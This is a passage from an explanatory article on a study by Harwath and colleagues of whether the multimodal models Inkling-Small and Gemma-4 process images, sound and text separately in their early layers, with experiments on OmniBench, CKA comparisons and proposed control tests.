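A second experiment tested whether the models need the modalities to interact in the early layers. Harwath and colleagues used OmniBench, a set of 1,142 questions that each require both a picture and a recording. They passed the picture, the recording and the question through the first layers separately, with padding in place of the missing inputs so that every token kept its position. At a chosen layer, they joined the three sets of states and ran the remaining layers as usual.

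With ordinary joint processing, Inkling-Small answered 43.8% of the questions correctly and Gemma-4 answered 40.4%. Accuracy changed little when the modalities were processed separately for up to about the first 12 layers. When separate processing continued further, accuracy eventually fell to 25% for Gemma-4, which is chance level, and to about 37% for Inkling-Small. The models can therefore do roughly the first quarter of their processing on these questions without any exchange between modalities. But both models were fairly weak at the task even with joint processing, and there were too few questions to reliably detect a loss of two or three points.

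The two experiments seem to conflict for Inkling-Small. Its image and sound states hardly depended on context at any depth, yet keeping the modalities apart after layer 12 lowered its accuracy. Harwath and colleagues found a likely explanation in the boundary tokens, which separate the picture, the recording and the text. After layer 12, the states of these tokens differed sharply between separate and joint processing. The model may therefore combine information from several modalities at the boundary tokens, even though they contain no picture or sound. Replacing only these tokens' states with those from joint processing would test this. If accuracy recovered, the boundary tokens would be carrying the combined information.

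### What this means for the first view

These results rule out the narrowest version of the first view, in which modalities stay separate only because developers join two pretrained networks. Neither model has a pretrained encoder, but the early layers still process images and sound largely on their own. The stages of sound processing are also similar to those in existing speech encoders. In both models, sound tokens first resembled basic acoustic features, then speech sounds at layers 7 to 8 and words at layer 9. From layer 10 onwards, they became more similar to representations of whole sentences.

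A broader version of the first view could still be correct, because images, sound and words still enter through different components. Harwath and colleagues also didn't measure the distance between image and text vectors. The components that produce the image tokens could add a constant offset, as a connector could in LLaVA, and CKA would not detect it.

The second view correctly predicts some separation in a model without a pretrained encoder, but there is a simpler explanation than uncaptioned detail. A few pixels or 40 milliseconds of sound have little to do with any particular word, so the model may have to recognize larger patterns before it can relate them to text.

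That explanation also fits the third view. Image tokens from a pretrained encoder already resemble middle-layer text representations when they enter the language model. In Gemma-4, the first 12 layers might turn raw pixels into similar representations. Applying LatentLens to each layer would test this. If the explanation is right, few image tokens should have fitting words at the input, and many more should have them by layer 12.

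### Independence from context is not modality-specificity

A token can be unaffected by its context and still use features that images and text share. Suppose a feature for stripes is active both on patches of a striped cat and on the word "striped". If changing the caption from "a striped cat" to "a red car" doesn't change the image tokens, the CKA between the image tokens before and after is 1, even though the feature responds to both modalities. Conversely, an image-only feature can be sensitive to context. For example, a feature for fur might become stronger when the question is about fur.

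The two models apply the same attention and feed-forward components, or the same pool of experts, to every modality, and Harwath and colleagues didn't identify which features respond to which modality. They trained small networks to imitate how Gemma-4's first 12 layers process sound. One with about 7% as many parameters as those layers performed nearly as well on most speech tasks, so processing sound takes far less capacity than the layers have. But the small network learned its own weights, so this doesn't show that Gemma-4 has a small group of neurons dedicated to sound.

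The independence may be due to limited attention range rather than modality. Both models restrict attention to nearby tokens in five of every six layers. In the first 12 layers of Gemma-4, apparently only layers 6 and 12 can attend to the whole input. If the input is long, text and images have little opportunity to affect each other before layer 12, and the same would be true of two distant passages of text.

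A text-only control could test whether this independence is specific to images and text. Researchers could put two unrelated texts in the same prompt, as far apart as the text and image were, and change one of them. If the other text's states stayed just as stable up to layer 12, the independence would be a general property of the early layers.
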